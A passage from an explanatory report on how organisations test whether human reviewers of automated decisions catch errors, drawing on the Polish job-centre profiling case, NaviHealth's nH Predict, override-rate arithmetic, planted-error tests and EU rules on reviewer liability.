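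The company with the 2,000 supplier payments should expect some effect of this kind. If 0.5% of payments are wrong and four reviewers together examine 250 a day, each reviewer sees a wrong payment about once every three working days, and so has good reason to expect that the next payment is correct. The 30% figure does not apply here, because checking an invoice is different from searching a picture.

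Better AI makes errors rarer still. If the error rate fell to 0.1% and the catch rate dropped from 70% to 40% because reviewers became less alert, only 0.06% of reviewed payments would go out wrong, instead of 0.15%. The company would still be better off, but its reviewers would stop only one wrong payment for every 2,500 payments they examined, down from one in about 290, and each review would cost the same as before.

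### Approving from habit

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these requests. The company was concerned that people who have to approve many requests stop paying attention to them, and it introduced an automated check that decides many of them instead.

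Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the 93% does not show how many bad ones got through. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that new users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble, which may well be a better use of their attention. An organisation that needs a person to decide each case under Article 22 of the GDPR cannot make the same change.

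Some reviewers use another AI system to do the review. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. The lender's log would not reveal this either, because it would show a file open for eight minutes whether the reviewer read it or pasted it into a chatbot.

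### The Polish job centres

From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles. It used 24 items, eight from existing records and the rest from an interview in which a counsellor chose among fixed answers. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. About one in three people were assigned the third profile, and most job centres had little to offer them.

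Counsellors were allowed to change the profile but hardly ever did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Many counsellors were familiar with the option, since 49.3% had used it at least once.

Changing a profile was unpleasant, though, because the counsellor had to type a justification and the software displayed a warning that it registered every change. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes an account of the training in which a trainer who had helped design the tool told staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it" and they would have to explain themselves. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* says staff left profiles unchanged mostly because they lacked the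 time to consider decisions in detail, and mentions repercussions from supervisors as a further reason.

Few corrections could also mean that the profiles were accurate, but there is good evidence that they were not. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, examined the algorithm and concluded that its designers had misconceived its basic variable and fitted the formula to their assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis. In an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch describes, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, yet their staff rarely corrected the result in individual cases.

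Counsellors could influence the result less visibly by deciding how to enter people's answers. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she chose "too much competition" if a person's main problem was having no address. Because counsellors chose these answers before the calculation, they had no correction to explain afterwards. The unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no right of appeal.

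The counsellors therefore influenced the profiles more than the correction rate of 0.58% suggests. They still used their judgement, but the warnings gave them a reason to do so where nobody could examine it. An organisation that makes open disagreement risky should expect its reviewers to do the same, for example by adjusting the income in a file until the system recommends the outcome they want.

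Most research before *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) concentrated on the limits of human cognition. That paper concludes from the Polish case that policy, organisation, professional standards and technology all affect how well front-line staff oversee an algorithm. An employer can change most of these conditions.

### A target for agreeing with nH Predict

NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, limited how far its case managers could depart from nH Predict, its algorithm for estimating rehabilitation stays. It measured how closely they kept to the estimates and cut the permitted margin from 3% to 1%. *Denied by AI*, a series by the US health news outlet STAT, reported that staff felt pressure to comply or face dismissal.

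Because the target applied to stays overall, a case manager could keep one patient longer and make up for it by shortening another's stay, but there was little room to do so. For 20 patients with an average estimate of 17 days, the estimates total 340 days. A 3% margin allows about ten extra days, and a 1% margin allows a little over three. One patient with a serious infection could use up all the extra days.

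NaviHealth told the STAT reporters Ross and Herman that it used the tool only as a guide to the help a patient might need, not to make coverage decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the target, because staff who face dismissal for departing from a guide will treat it as an instruction.

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. The insurer had covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company deliberately used the target to limit its employees' discretion.

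The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that those who did won about 90% of the time. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so some posts about the case are wrong to apply that rate to all denials. But a company that loses about 90% of appeals still has good reason to examine the denials nobody appealed.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims. He let those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith continue because, under the plan documents, clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The allegations about the algorithm remain unproven. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the insurer Humana faces a class action over the same tool, based on nearly identical facts.

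### Changing what the reviewer sees

One remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI system. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

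Judging a case before seeing the AI system's output also has a disadvantage. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this approach with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed less with the AI system afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They had anchored on their own first impression, so any prejudice in that impression would also be harder to correct.

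It also takes time. If it lengthened the lender's average review from eight minutes to ten, the lender would need 23 reviewers instead of 18 to keep the same slack. Doing it for one file in ten would add only two hours of work a day, though the other 540 files would get no direct benefit. It would still keep reviewers in practice, and the lender could compare their answers with the model's, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests.

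The Dutch authority prefers showing the specific concern, such as a risk of burglary or vandalism, to showing a general risk score. It also prefers neutral colours to red ones. This seems sensible, but reasons can also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. In a 2021 experiment summarised by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. They chose significantly less accurately when the system recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited, easily understood explanation.

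Giving a reason for an output probably helps reviewers catch errors mainly when they can check that reason. "Income too low for this loan" sounds plausible for almost any refused applicant. If the reason is "Monthly income of €1,900, from the payslip dated 3 March", the reviewer can open the payslip and may find that it shows €2,900. Checking takes longer than reading a score, and it will not reveal what the system has left out.

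A fraud team that sees only flagged accounts soon learns that a flag usually means fraud. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests adding random people whom the algorithm did not flag, so that reviewers cannot trust the selection blindly. This works only if the screen does not show who was flagged. If 95 of every 100 flags are right, five of every 100 people the team reviews are innocent. Adding 25 unflagged people, nearly all of them innocent, raises that to about 30 in 125.

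The luggage research offers some support for this. In a 2007 follow-up study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones afterwards. In the fraud example, however, the mixing adds a quarter to the workload and exposes people to scrutiny they did nothing to prompt. The Dutch authority warns that further investigation can significantly affect a person, so the team should rely on data it already holds and not contact unflagged customers.

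This remedy would not help the lender because its reviewers already receive every application. The lender could instead give them some files without a recommendation, so that they have to assess the applicant themselves. Each of these reviews costs about as much as an ordinary assessment without the system.

### Changing what it costs to disagree

Reviewers need the authority to change a result and must know how to do it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a manager who receives an automatic warning about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but has never learned how to correct the system. According to Digital Policy Alert, the final version of the guidance calls for genuine authority to override decisions.

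A reviewer who needs a manager's consent for each change has little real authority. Suppose the lender's reviewers want to correct 21 recommendations a day and a manager spends ten minutes on each. That takes three and a half hours of the manager's day, and reviewers will soon sense that more requests are unwelcome. The manager could instead check a weekly sample of files after the decisions have gone out. The sample should include confirmed recommendations as well as changed ones, because if the manager checks only the changes, reviewers will learn that confirming is safer.

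Reviewers also disagree less when disagreeing creates extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a controlled annotation task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. People sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than enthusiasts did.

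The lender should therefore require a short written reason whether a reviewer agrees or disagrees, unlike the Polish software, which asked for one only when they disagreed. It needs these reasons anyway as evidence of its reviews. This slows down most files, but agreeing no longer saves the reviewer from writing a note. Free discretion can also let in reviewers' own prejudices, and the notes help the lender find them if it compares the changes across groups of applicants.

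Adding a second reviewer is expensive, and the evidence that it helps is weak. In a flight simulator study from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews followed wrong automated instructions as often as people working alone, and were just as likely to miss events that the automation had not reported. The systems were primitive by today's standards, but a wrong display can still fool two people. The Dutch authority recommends teams partly because they spread the mental load of decisions with serious consequences.

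*No penalty for reasoned disagreement.* The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says an organisation should not punish reviewers for mistakes, but it also expects their work to be checked for quality and warns that monitoring can make them less willing to question an algorithm. These aims are compatible if reviewers are accountable for their accuracy rather than for agreeing with the algorithm. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people who expected to account for their accuracy or overall performance relied less on automation. NaviHealth's case managers, by contrast, had to account for how far they strayed from an estimate.

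The Joint Research Centre's interviews suggest that removing formal penalties is not enough to get reviewers to reject wrong outputs. The professionals interviewed tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and according to the EDPS they did so even when those interests were only implicit. For example, a credit officer whose bonus depends on low default rates might confirm a doubtful refusal even without a warning on the screen.

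### Green's case against relying on oversight

Some critics think these remedies address the wrong problem. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. The first is that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, their corrections often make the result worse, and explanations do not reliably help.

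The second flaw is that if oversight does not work, a rule requiring it makes a faulty system look safe. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. Responsibility then moves from the people who chose the system to the person who has to operate it, though how far the law allows this is a separate question.

Green proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and present evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could not adopt the system without democratic approval.

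The Polish algorithm would have struggled to pass either stage. The labour ministry refused to disclose how it worked until a court ruled against the ministry in 2016. The ministry had also presented the tool as objective and scientific, although nobody had shown beforehand that counsellors would correct its mistakes.

Defenders of human oversight reply that failures like this show bad design and not a general human incapacity. The EDPS adopts four conditions from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues, who regard them as necessary for effective oversight:

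1. The system gives reviewers a means to intervene and override its decisions.
2. Reviewers have access to the information they need to evaluate a decision.
3. They have the agency to override it when appropriate.
4. Their intentions fit the role, so that they are trying to reach fair decisions and not, say, to meet a quota.

Polish counsellors formally had the first but largely lacked the second and third, and NaviHealth's target worked against the third and fourth. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) adds that processing that poses a high risk to people needs more formal and robust oversight than processing that poses a low risk.

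Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out that catching errors is only one purpose of oversight. It also keeps a person answerable for the decision and lets someone respond to circumstances the system has no information about. Their example is a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns of a learning disability or difficulties at home. They accept many objections to oversight, and think the AI Act supports oversight only partly because it lacks provisions on how the organisation itself should oversee the system and how long oversight should last.

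### How the two positions hold up

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either when people alone outperformed the system, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the system was stronger. The experiments predate the current models, which probably outperform people on many more tasks.

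This evidence supports Green on the approval step that most organisations set up, where a reviewer looks at the same data as the system for a shorter time, but not the broader claim that people cannot oversee AI systems. Very experienced radiologists corrected almost half of the wrong suggestions, and people who made their own judgement before seeing the advice relied less on it when it was bad. Reviewers also have an advantage when they can phone the applicant or read a document the model never received, which most of the experiments did not allow.

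The four conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A reviewer may have the information, the power to intervene and the best intentions, and still approve a wrong output because the last 200 were right. Nobody has yet shown that an approval step that meets all four conditions reliably catches errors. Green's demand for evidence before a system goes into use is therefore reasonable, and a private lender could meet it before any law requires it.

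However, his institutional oversight cannot replace the reviewer under EU law. A decision that no human examined is still solely automated, even if a parliament approved the algorithm, so it would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

Institutions are also slow, though in Poland they eventually did what the counsellors could not. The Supreme Audit Office found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and the Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court. AlgorithmWatch reports that the court ruled against the system in 2018 because the government, not parliament, had decided what data it could use, and that the government moved to abolish it by December 2019. By then job centres had been profiling people for five years, and a homeless person recorded as facing "too much competition" had needed help from someone present when they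 were profiled.

The lender should have an analyst who can see all 600 decisions a day look for discrimination and recurring errors. The reviewers should look for facts about each applicant that the model did not have or got wrong.

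## Testing whether the review changes anything

An organisation can give its reviewers time, information and authority and still not know how many errors they catch. It usually has an override rate, which is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. In its consultation draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called counting overrides a simple method and a starting point for further investigation. According to Digital Policy Alert, the final guidance still includes override rates among the metrics for ongoing monitoring.

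### What an override rate can prove

A low override rate can mean that the system is accurate or that reviewers are inattentive, so it is as ambiguous as the banks' high rate of agreement in SCHUFA. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives the example of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, which does not show whether they judged the cases for themselves.

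The rate tells an organisation much more once it knows how often the system is wrong. Suppose that 4% of the hypothetical lender's 600 daily recommendations are wrong and that reviewers override 0.4%. That makes 24 errors and 2.4 overrides a day. Even if every override corrected a real error, reviewers would catch only 10% of the errors. In general,

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate.

The result is an upper limit, because some overrides change recommendations that were right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, says that someone who never overrides a system with a known error rate "is not reviewing". This holds only over enough cases. At a 4% error rate, there is a 44% chance that 20 files contain no errors, but only about a 0.2% chance that 150 files contain none.

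A high override rate proves much less than a low one. If reviewers override 4% of the recommendations, those 24 overrides may have corrected all 24 errors or rejected 24 correct recommendations. For this reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading correction rates together with the reasons for rejection, the time reviewers spent and a qualitative review of cases.

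The lender cannot get the error rate from its loan results. It eventually learns from missed repayments about some of the people it should have refused, but the people it wrongly refused never get the chance to repay. The lender therefore has to investigate a random sample of files, as it did for its timing trial. If it finds 16 wrong recommendations in 400 files, its estimate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 6.4%. The ceiling on the catch rate is then between 6% and 16%, which is low enough to act on without a larger sample.

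### Checks that need only the log

*Time per case.* In the lender's timing trial, reviews took eight minutes on average, with a standard deviation of six minutes. If the everyday log shows an average of 40 seconds, most files cannot have had a proper review. An average of eight minutes with a standard deviation of one would also be suspicious, because it would mean reviewers were spending little more time on the hardest files than on the easiest.

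Reviewers can easily fake long review times, and a manager who sets a minimum time per file should expect them to leave files open until it has passed. A faster review is not necessarily better either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check the work of AI agents. With a new interface, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

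*Override rates by reviewer and hour.* Over 20 working days, the lender's four reviewers handle 3,000 files each and make 48 overrides between them. Suppose one of them made 36 and the other three made four each. If the software allocates files at random, each reviewer had about 120 wrong recommendations to find. The most active reviewer then caught at most 30% of them, and each of the others at most about 3%. The team's figure of 10% doesn't show this difference. An override rate that drops sharply towards the end of every day suggests fatigue.

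These comparisons are misleading if the files differ, for example because one reviewer gets all the self-employed applicants. They also do not show whether the overrides were right. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests tracking override frequency and error detection and reporting both to management. Turning the override rate into a target would be a mistake, because reviewers can meet it by changing a few borderline recommendations each day.

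### Blind re-examination

In a blind re-examination, an experienced reviewer judges a random sample of decided files without seeing the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The lender can then estimate how often the system is wrong, how many of its errors the first reviewer caught, and how often that reviewer changed a correct recommendation.

The lender can start with the overrides because there are only 48, and re-examining them all costs about €288 at €6 a file. If 36 of them were right, reviewers caught 7.5% of the roughly 480 errors that month and introduced 12 new ones, leaving applicants with 24 fewer errors than the system would have made alone. This net figure is the most direct measure of whether the review improves decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of effective oversight, and the most demanding one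 also requires limiting the risks that human intervention introduces.

Finding the errors that reviewers missed costs much more. At a 4% error rate, the lender must re-examine about 1,500 files to find 60 errors, which takes 200 hours and costs €9,000. The company with the AI payment agent, where 0.5% of payments are wrong, would need to check 12,000 payments to find as many, which would cost €36,000.

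The second opinion can be wrong too. If two careful credit officers, working separately, disagree on 5% of files, the lender cannot treat a 4% disagreement with the system as a 4% error rate. It needs a third person to settle the disputed files, checking documents or calling the applicant where necessary. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how to check AI systems in public services, has the same limitation because it measured correctness by agreement with human labels, which may be wrong.

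The EDPS gives 10% as an example sampling rate and wants the sample to include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. At that rate, the lender would re-examine 60 files a day, which would take eight hours. The EDPS also warns that sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect and may already have harmed someone. The lender could avoid this by holding back the sampled decisions until they have been re-examined. Software should choose the files after the first reviewer has decided. A manager choosing them could pick tidy files, and a reviewer who knows which files are in the sample will take more care over them.

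### Planted errors

A planted error is a deliberately wrong output that an organisation shows a reviewer as a test and prevents from taking effect. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests repeating such tests regularly and compares them to mystery shopping. Security screeners already use a similar method called Threat Image Projection. According to the EDPS, the software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they spotted each one.

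The lender knows in advance which outputs are wrong, so it can observe 60 of them in eight hours of review time instead of 200 hours, although someone has to prepare the files.

Suppose that reviewers catch 42 of 60 planted errors, or 70%. Another 60 tests would probably give a slightly different result. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a range of plausible values for the true catch rate:

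(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.70), n is the number of tests (60) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives 0.688 ± 0.113, so the true catch rate is probably between about 57% and 80%. More tests narrow the range, but slowly:

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 60 | 42 | 57% to 80% |
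| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% |
| 320 | 224 | 65% to 75% |

The number of tests the lender needs depends on what it wants to decide. If it has set a minimum catch rate of 50%, 42 out of 60 is good enough, because the whole interval lies above the minimum. If the minimum is 60%, the same result is inconclusive. A team with a true catch rate of 70% would need about 180 tests to have an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 60%. To have the same chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% after a redesign, the lender would need about 290 tests before the change and 290 after it.

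Sixty tests are therefore enough to find out whether an approval step works at all, but too few to fine-tune it and certainly too few to rank the reviewers. With 15 tests for each of the four reviewers, the interval for the catch rate of someone who catches ten is 42% to 85%.

### What planted errors miss

The result depends heavily on which errors the lender plants. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts recognised 44% of the planted errors overall. They recognised 29% of ratings that were two points off and 55% of those four points off.

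Suppose that half of the lender's 60 planted errors are obvious and half are subtle, and that reviewers catch 27 of the 30 obvious ones and 15 of the 30 subtle ones, which is still 42 out of 60. If 80% of the system's real errors are subtle, the catch rate in everyday work is only about 58%. The lender should copy its planted errors from real ones found through blind re-examination, and keep the same proportions of obvious and subtle errors. Someone outside the credit department should choose them, because a manager who wants a good result could get one by planting more obvious errors.

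The lender must also count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with 10% of the correct outputs. If the lender's reviewers rejected outputs at the same rates, they would stop about 11 of the 24 wrong recommendations each day, along with 58 of the 576 correct ones. Their override rate would be over 11%, which might make them look diligent.

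Reviewers can also notice an error without acting on it. The same experts changed their own ratings in 21% of instances when the system's output was wrong and in 17% when it was right, so the errors affected their ratings far less than they affected their comments on the output. The lender should count a planted error as caught only if the reviewer changes or rejects the recommendation.

Reviewers find errors more easily when errors are common, so a burst of tests will overstate how many they normally catch. If the lender plants three errors a day, 60 tests will take 20 working days and raise the number of wrong recommendations only from 24 to 27 a day. The payments company has just over one real error a day among the 250 payments that people review, so three planted ones would more than triple the total. One test every other day would be more realistic, but 60 tests would then take almost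 six months. The company might reasonably prefer frequent tests because they keep reviewers alert, as long as it continues them after measuring the catch rate.

Reviewers can cheat by warning each other about the test files or by learning to recognise them, for instance because invented applicants have no old correspondence. A sudden rise in the catch rate, with no change in how often reviewers override real decisions, is a sign that this has happened.

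### Keeping tests safe and fair

A planted error must never affect a real person. The EDPS accepts such tests only where they do not harm individuals or operators' performance. The safest test uses an invented applicant. The software must flag the file as a test without showing this to the reviewer, and it must block whatever normally follows a decision, such as a letter, a report to a credit agency or a payment. If the lender plants the error in a real application instead, an employee who knows about the test must decide that application properly before the lender replies. The lender should also keep test files out of its lending statistics and the data it uses to retrain the model.

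Reviewers should know that tests occur, why the lender runs them and who will see the results, but not which files are tests. Monitoring can discourage disagreement, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that how an organisation conducts and explains it can help prevent this. It would make sense to tell reviewers each test result soon afterwards and to use the results to improve the approval step. The EDPS recommends looking for the underlying cause of a failure instead of someone to blame. For example, if three reviewers miss the same misread payslip, the lender should probably change the screen.

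### Decisions without the system

The most expensive test is to have reviewers decide some cases without any recommendation, which both the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the EDPS suggest doing regularly. The test shows how strongly the recommendation influences reviewers. The lender could take 200 files for which the system recommends refusal and show reviewers the recommendation for a random half. Suppose they refuse 97 of the 100 applicants whose recommendation they see and 78 of the other 100. The recommendation then adds about 19 refusals per 100 files, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 28. This is much better evidence of reviewers' independence than an agreement rate, the only evidence anyone could have offered in a case like SCHUFA.

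At 20 minutes per file, the 100 unaided decisions take about 33 hours. Comparing the two groups does not show which was right, because some of the 19 extra refusals may have prevented loans that the applicants could not repay. Someone still has to investigate the files on which the groups differ.

Unaided decisions also show whether reviewers can still do the job. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regularly measuring how many planted faults reviewers find without help, on the grounds that a competent reviewer can do the task alone. An organisation can spoil this test by giving it only to its best reviewers, or by leaving the score visible elsewhere in the software.

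### Records that let an outsider reconstruct a review

Test results describe reviews in general, but a refused applicant will ask about one decision. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not show what its staff did. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a user discussion on a forum hosted by the European Commission, Phiri asked whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrode an AI recommendation, what the clinician saw and whether it was still possible to intervene (Phiri, 2026). Royce Priem, another participant, answered that such facts exist only at the moment of decision, so an organisation must record them then.

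The following records would let an outsider follow what happened:

| What to record | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|
| The recommendation, score, reasons and warnings on the reviewer's screen | Whether the reviewer had enough information to disagree |
| The version of the system and its settings, such as the cut-off score | Whether a known fault affected this case |
| When the reviewer opened and closed the file, and which documents they opened | Whether they could have considered the relevant facts |
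| The output before and after the review | What the reviewer changed |
| The reviewer's reason, written before the decision took effect | Whether they considered this particular case |
| When the letter, payment or block took effect | Whether the review could still change the outcome |

For one applicant, the record might show that version 4.2 of the model recommended refusal because of a monthly income of €1,900. It might also show that the reviewer opened the file at 10:14, spent 70 seconds on the payslip, corrected the income to €2,900, and accepted the application at 10:23 with the note "Model misread the payslip." An outsider could then check the corrected income against the original payslip.

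Logs are better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. If nobody opened the payslip, nobody compared it with the income on the screen, but a reviewer who had it open for 70 seconds may still not have read it. A written reason that mentions information the system did not have is stronger evidence. However, reviewers can paste the same sentence into hundreds of files, so an auditor should search for identical notes. In the forum discussion, Mototsugu Shiraki pointed out that people can rewrite a rationale later to match the outcome. The software should therefore give each note a fixed timestamp and keep the earlier version if anyone edits it.

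Recording every mouse movement would add little evidence and could discourage open disagreement, as the warnings in the Polish software did. The lender should limit who can see results about individual reviewers. It will usually need to keep the records for longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs.

### Research on testing compliance with Article 14

The AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, but nobody has settled how to test for that. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the system has a stop button and that reviewers have been trained and told about automation bias. In an empirical test, reviewers would work with the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they detected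 wrong outputs and overrode them correctly.

Checklists are easy to carry out, but the lender could tick every item with a catch rate below 10%. Empirical tests would expose this, but they need people who know how to design and interpret them, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests. Some aims are hard to test by either method. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. Theirs is a position paper and reports no trial.

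The lender has good reason to reverse that order and test reviewers with planted errors before completing the checklist. A catch rate of 10% is far more informative than a completed checklist, and most organisations that can afford four reviewers can plant 60 errors. The checklist can then help the lender find out why reviewers missed the errors.

A low catch rate alone would not show that the provider has breached Article 14, because the lender may have given its reviewers too little time. Testing reviewers both with ample time and on an ordinary day would help to separate the causes. If they catch 70% of planted errors with ample time and 10% on an ordinary day, the system allows effective oversight and the lender's staffing prevents it. If they catch only 15% with ample time and good training, the information the provider supplies is a more likely cause.

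Later work has mostly improved the checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists checks such as whether a person can take control at any time and whether the system keeps an audit trail. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has more probing questions, such as how an employer logs and traces overrides and whether reviewers' disagreements lead to updates of the system. However, *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that only four of the compliance tools it examined covered the Act's record-keeping article.

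Gaube and colleagues developed a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. This finding is useful for the design, but they did not measure whether the overseers caught errors. They also acknowledge that compliance criteria remain hard to turn into tests. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) raises the deeper problem that no objective standard determines when oversight is "safe enough".

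The trials that measure people's performance, such as those on teaching videos and AI agents, did not test compliance with Article 14. *Beyond accuracy* examined which outputs a system sends to reviewers and left the reviewers' own decisions to further research. Within the AI industry, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) found no published test of how reliably human reviewers catch the problems that automated monitors pass on to them. An organisation that measures its reviewers' catch rate is therefore ahead of the published research, but it has no official pass mark to aim for.

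### When to redesign or suspend the approval step

Without a pass mark, the organisation should set its own limits before it sees any results. Langer and colleagues warn that in hindsight people can defend any arrangement as the best possible one. These findings should lead to a change:

- **The catch rate is clearly too low.** If the lender's minimum is 50% and reviewers catch 12 of 60 planted errors, the interval is 12% to 32% and more testing is unnecessary. If the interval includes the minimum, the lender should test further.
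- **Reviewers introduce as many errors as they correct.** They may need better information or training, or clearer rules on when to depart from the recommendation.
- **Refusals went out although nobody had opened the file.** The lender should treat these as solely automated decisions, even if its average review time looks respectable.
- **Reviewers have to override the system constantly.** The EDPS regards this as a sign of poor design and says that such a system should not go into production until the organisation has dealt with the risks.
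- **A planted error reached a real person.** The lender should stop the tests, correct the decision and repair the block before it resumes them.

A redesign is enough if the lender can protect applicants while it makes the changes, for example by sending out only refusals that someone has properly examined. If it cannot, it should suspend the system. Suspending only the review would make matters worse, because the system's decisions would then take effect without any human check. The EDPS wants operators themselves to be able to halt a system without fear of reprisal when they suspect a fault that affects many cases.

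The lender should repeat the tests after each significant change to the model, since reviewers who know the old version's mistakes may not recognise the new one's. It should also look for wrong refusals among the decisions it has already sent out and offer those applicants a new decision. At a catch rate of 10%, about 22 wrong recommendations a day took effect, or more than 400 in a month.

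## When the employee who approved a decision can be held liable

If the lender finds that hundreds of wrong recommendations took effect, its managers may want to know which reviewer approved them. EU law gives them little basis for making that person pay. The AI Act's duties for deployers fall on the organisation that uses the system, and an employee who works with it on the employer's behalf is not a deployer. The GDPR places its duties mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Fines under both laws therefore target the organisation, and a claim against the employee has to rest on national law. (A self-employed person who uses an AI system in their own business is the deployer, and has no employer to share the responsibility.)

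No European court appears to have held an employee personally liable for approving an AI system's output. The national rules on employee liability come from disputes about lorries, share orders and a helicopter, but courts would probably apply them to AI approvals because they depend on what the employee did wrong, not on the tool used.

A reviewer can face four kinds of consequences:

- **A claim by the injured person.** Someone whom the decision harmed sues the reviewer for compensation.
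- **Recourse by the employer.** The employer bears the loss, or compensates the injured person, and then tries to recover the money from the reviewer.
- **Discipline or dismissal.** The employer reprimands, demotes or dismisses the reviewer.
- **Professional or criminal liability.** A professional body withdraws a licence, for example, or a prosecutor brings charges.

The conditions for dismissal and for owing an employer money differ, so a reviewer can lose their job without having to pay anything. A French haulage company dismissed a driver who had knowingly driven its lorries after his licence expired. A court in Lyon upheld the dismissal and ordered him to pay the company €2,500. The Cour de cassation (2017), France's highest court for such disputes, left the dismissal in place but cancelled the payment, because his fault was not the kind that lets an employer claim money.

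Criminal liability is unlikely for an honest mistake about money. A reviewer who knowingly approves a friend's false invoice commits a crime, but one who overlooks a forged invoice normally does not. Reviewers whose decisions affect people's physical safety, such as clinicians who approve a dose, face a greater risk of criminal liability, because many countries punish carelessness that injures or kills someone. Professional bodies can also discipline clinicians, even if nobody sues.

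### Claims by people outside the company

Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same position. An employer must usually compensate people whom its employees negligently harm in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. German law lets an employer avoid this liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully, except when a customer sues under a contract.

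Whether the injured person can also sue the employee depends on the country. France protects employees most. The French rule is named after Costedoat, a pilot who sprayed herbicide on rice fields from a helicopter. The wind carried it onto a neighbour's plants, and the appeal court held him liable because he should have refused to spray in that weather. The Cour de cassation (2000) overturned this ruling because nobody had claimed that he went beyond the task his employer had given him. An employee who stays within that task "does not incur personal liability", in the translation in University of Texas School of Law's *Responsibility for the conduct of others*.

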